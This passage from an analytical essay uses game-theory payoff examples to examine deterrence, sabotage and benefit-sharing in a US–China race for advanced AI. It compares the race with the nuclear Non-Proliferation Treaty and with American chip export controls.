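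Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, dispute the assumed loss of 5. They argue that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well keep racing. If the extra loss is zero, racing remains worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and would face harsher measures the longer it persisted. This makes racing less attractive, but mostly by raising the risk of war, which the saboteur would share.

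### When sabotage becomes routine

A RAND model suggests that states might carry out the threat of sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

In a version of Root's game with simpler numbers, each country gets 10 if neither attacks. Sabotage takes 8 from the victim and gives the attacker 3, because the attacker values falling less far behind or getting further ahead. A lone saboteur gets 13 and its victim 2, and if both attack, each gets 5. Each country gains 3 by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, even though both would prefer peace. In MAIM the fear of sabotage prevents a race, whereas in Root's game the sabotage happens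 and both countries end up worse off.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the option of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, since Oye expected repetition to help in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It probably hurts here because an advantage in AI carries over from one round to the next, so a state can't safely wait to punish cheating. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI that pursues the wrong goals. In the simpler example, any shared loss above 3 for each act of sabotage would stop the sabotage.

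### Detection, timing and escalation

Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they cannot detect a better algorithm this way. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could miss a real bid for dominance, or bomb a data centre that was only running a national cloud service. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects still need enormous buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily, and that most laboratories have poor security. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think better algorithms will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres.

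Even a well-informed rival would have no time to respond if automated research led to superintelligence within days or weeks, as one critic fears. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest this step would take months to years. They also suggest that states could agree on earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. But a state that plans to act earlier will have weaker evidence that it needs to.

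Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work, pointing out that no rival has brought down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. They also name a fairly specific red line, a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help.

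Escalation is the most serious difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race for superintelligence would bring this danger anyway, and that agreed steps would at least make it more manageable. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran, however, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and it still recovered from sabotage. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of its centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

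Delaney puts the chance that all this will slow American AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent. He multiplies his own guesses for three events that would all have to happen: a 70 percent chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

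His first guess also shows that arguing against the winner-takes-all belief can weaken the threat behind MAIM. China would risk a war only if it believed that losing the race meant losing its independence. If Fearon or Ding persuaded China's leaders otherwise, or if those leaders expected to stay only a few months behind, they would have little reason to attack and the United States would have little reason to fear an attack. MAIM therefore works only if both governments hold the belief that the sceptics are trying to weaken. Publicising the threat might even spread that belief, because a state that prepares to bomb data centres shows how valuable it thinks they are.

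Some RAND researchers want to make losing the race less dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for whatever advanced AI brings, partly by developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less to lose by holding back, which means a lower *L* in the worked example. Its rival might still see those preparations as an attempt to make the country safe enough to race.

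## Offers to share the benefits of AI

A country has less to fear from losing the AI race if the winner has promised it part of the gains. It may also be more willing to keep to a joint limit if it expects new medicines, computing power or a say in a joint project in return. The best historical test of such offers came when the nuclear powers shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build bombs.

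### Why a state has to be able to lose its share

In Aldana's 2018 formulas, a state keeps its share even if it races, so a bigger share does not reduce the temptation to cheat. Sharing works much better if a state that races forfeits its share. The table below uses the worked example with perceived harm at 15 and again lists a state's own choice first.

| What happens to the share of a state that races alone | CC | DC | CD | DD | Result |
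|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps the share | 2.5 | 4 | −6 | −3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| It loses the share | 2.5 | 0 | −6 | −3 | Stag Hunt |
| It loses the share to the other state | 2.5 | 0 | −2 | −3 | Cooperation is dominant |

Forfeiture turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt without making either state more afraid. If the forfeited share goes to the state that held back, coming second also hurts less, and holding back becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. (This assumes that the joint project does just as well after the cheater leaves.)

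Sharing benefits deters cheating only if somebody notices the cheating in time to withdraw them. In the second row, racing alone brings 4 if undetected and 0 if detected, so the chance of detection has to be above 37.5 percent for mutual restraint to be worth more. Some benefits also can't be withdrawn. A company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that a customer has downloaded or take back the training an engineer has received.

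### The dispute over relative gains

A state may refuse a deal that would make it richer because the other state would gain more. The realist political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberal scholars had underestimated this problem. With no world government to protect it, a state has to worry that a partner that gains more now could threaten it later. Grieco wrote a state's utility as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is how much it cares about the gap.

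Even a small *k* can cancel the effect of forfeiture. In the second row of the table, a state that races alone gets 0 and its rival gets −6. If *k* is 0.5, the state values that lead at 3, more than the 2.5 it gets from mutual restraint, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. An unequal split is even harder to accept. If the leader took three quarters of the joint benefits, the follower would get 0.5 and the leader 4.5. A follower with *k* = 1 would value that deal at −3.5 and would prefer an open race, which it values at −3.

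Duncan Snidal agreed that relative gains hinder cooperation when there are only two states. But *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) argued that they matter much less if the game was not a Prisoner's Dilemma to begin with, and even less with more than two competitors. A state that turns down a good deal to hold back one partner will fall behind the others that are still making deals.

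Robert Powell thought the question was badly posed. He argued that a state's *k* isn't fixed. States care about relative gains when a partner could use them to win a war with few losses, and much less when fighting would be ruinous for everyone. Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated the problem in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model left out other reasons to care about relative gains. Snidal offered another proof that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows.

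An AI race between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, in which even Snidal expected cooperation to be difficult. Whether Powell's condition holds depends on what each government thinks a lead in AI could do. If Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed state would stay safe from a far richer rival, both governments could accept a somewhat unequal split. If either believes that superintelligence could disable its missiles, a share of the economic benefits won't compensate it for that danger. Sharing is therefore more likely to win over the many countries that aren't competing for the lead than the one rival whose restraint matters most.

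### Atoms for Peace and the treaty bargain

The United States once offered to share nuclear technology with its main rival. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once the controls were running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

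President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace proposal of December 1953 was less ambitious. The nuclear powers would give some uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but suppliers delivered most of the reactors, fuel and training through agreements with individual countries. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had warned the Americans that the proposal would spread material for making bombs.

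Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to develop civilian nuclear technology and to receive help doing so. The five recognised nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Almost every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea joined, took civilian help and then left to build bombs.

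Political scientists disagree about whether the civilian help made weapons more or less likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and found that countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. The best-known example, described in a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, is India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes.

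Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted power reactors instead of agreements and found no clear link to weapons programmes. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.25 percent for other countries. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, 0.51 percent compared with 0.20 percent. But the 0.17 percent represents only one weapons programme in 592 observations, and the 0.51 percent represents four in 780. Miller found no significant effect in either direction in any of his nine statistical models, and he acknowledges that with so few cases he might have missed one.

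The two findings may be compatible. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They may have gained knowledge without becoming dependent on suppliers. A country that runs reactors usually needs foreign fuel and parts, and its suppliers and inspectors can see much of what it does. Miller argues that this makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more painful. In 1975, for example, American pressure, including a threat to a power reactor's financing, helped persuade South Korea to ratify the treaty. Suppliers also tightened their terms. Since 1978 the United States has exported nuclear technology only to countries that accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and the other main suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

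Neither study proves cause and effect, because a government already considering a nuclear bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. But they suggest that sharing is safer when the supplier can see how the recipient uses the benefit and can stop providing it.

The nuclear bargain is weaker evidence about a race between leaders because it was meant to keep countries without bombs from acquiring them. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up nothing immediately, and their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s.

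### Chips, laboratories and a share of the proceeds

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to reactor fuel, since few companies make them and developers need huge numbers. The Biden administration tried to trade access to them for promises. From October 2024, approved data centres abroad could buy American chips without a separate licence for every shipment if their host governments gave assurances that the technology would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A broader rule followed in January 2025. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as giving places that accept safety and security conditions access to the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

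These conditions were mainly meant to stop thieves and middlemen from passing the technology to China. A buyer that met them could train whatever it liked. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a tougher exchange, in which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. A country that raced anyway would lose its next shipment, but the chips it already had would keep working for years.

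*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices built into the chips could enforce the agreed limits. The paper also considers a leader that sees no reason to sign. A follower could offer that leader concessions, whereas in most benefit-sharing schemes the leader makes the offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader values an equal treaty at 1, winning at 2, and losing or a catastrophe at 0, and has an 80 percent chance of winning a race that doesn't end in disaster. If it puts the chance of disaster at 40 percent, racing is worth 0.96, less than the treaty, so it will sign. At 25 percent, racing is worth 1.2, so the follower has to offer concessions worth at least 0.2 to the leader.

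A joint laboratory would share the work as well as the results. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a single international institution for developing advanced AI, whose members would ban such work everywhere else and divide the benefits equitably. Countries that would otherwise be bystanders would get a say in how AI develops. But members could still take the benefits and race in secret, using what their scientists had learned at the laboratory. Fuhrmann found the same problem with nuclear training. The proposal's security checks on staff wouldn't solve it, because a scientist can be loyal to a government that is cheating.

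Later offers to share AI's benefits tend to leave China out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Allies would contribute money and resources in return for access and a vote. The paper argues that a rival would find this less threatening than a purely American project, because no single leader could secretly decide to use the AI in a surprise attack. It concedes that the US government might dislike sharing decisions and benefits. Such a partnership would give China some reassurance, but no benefits that it could lose by racing.

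The scheme in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, is closest to the nuclear bargain. Countries behind the frontier would receive AI resources and technology for signing a safety treaty, and the leading countries might gain customers. Members would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries outside the system to earn certification. That gives a small country a strong reason to comply, but it would do less to deter the United States or China, which have large home markets and could develop AI without the other members' help.

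*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that what states want from an agreement may depend heavily on how far the leader is ahead of the next state. It adds that states with high hopes for AI will want an accurate test of when they can safely relax the limits. These states may value a credible way out of the agreement more than a share of the benefits it produces in the meantime.

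### What China offers other countries

In July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan, and President Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Xi presented the organisation as a response to calls from the Global South (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

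Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download. A government that distrusts American companies can run these models on its own computers, where nobody in the United States or China can switch them off.

Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these offers don't require restraint in return for benefits. People who download a model promise nothing about how fast their country will develop AI, and the reported aims of the new organisation don't include a limit on development. China probably gains friends, customers and influence over technical standards. Its offers might make other countries less afraid of being left behind, but few of those countries were going to race for superintelligence anyway. Washington may see them as an attempt to win the contest over whose AI the world uses.

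### Chip controls as the opposite policy

American export controls withhold a benefit instead of sharing it. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has changed the rules repeatedly since.

In January 2026 the United States set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and buyers had to keep unauthorised users from renting the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters in China still needed licences wherever in the world they took delivery. According to Mondaq, this requirement applied even though the government had stopped enforcing the January 2025 rule.

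The rule of 16 November 2026 targets chips that Chinese companies rent abroad (CBS News, *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, 2026). It also requires licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, and companies with existing deals have 90 days to get the licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Indonesia and Brazil had joined China's new AI organisation four months earlier, though the stated reason for including them was the risk of diversion. The rule took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026), the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

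Supporters can argue that export controls make an agreement easier to reach, because they make Washington surer of its lead and leave China with fewer places to hide a large project. The controls also give the United States something to trade. In the truce of autumn 2025, it suspended a rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended new limits on exports of rare earth minerals. But the deal did not limit AI.

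The argument against the controls is that they convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep China permanently behind. Chinese suspicion of Amodei's speed limit is consistent with this, as is Chinese officials' protest against American restrictions at the May 2024 Geneva talks on AI risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wide gap can also leave the leader willing to pause while the laggard does best by racing. The controls may also be reducing their own bargaining value. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale, which suggests they would rather build up Chinese suppliers than depend on American permission.

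No study seems to have measured whether the controls changed China's willingness to accept limits on AI. China agreed to AI talks in 2026 while the controls were in force, but the talks never tested whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States.

The controls have probably done more to make a slowdown tolerable in Washington than in Beijing. None of these rules offers China more chips if it limits its AI development, which is an important gap if they are meant to change China's payoffs. South Korea gave way in 1975 partly because it had a reactor project to lose and knew what it had to do to keep it. A Chinese company that can't get American chips has no supply to lose by racing. Rented computing power would be one of the easier benefits to make conditional, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer overnight, but customers can also easily disguise who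 is using it. The November rule tries to block that kind of access.
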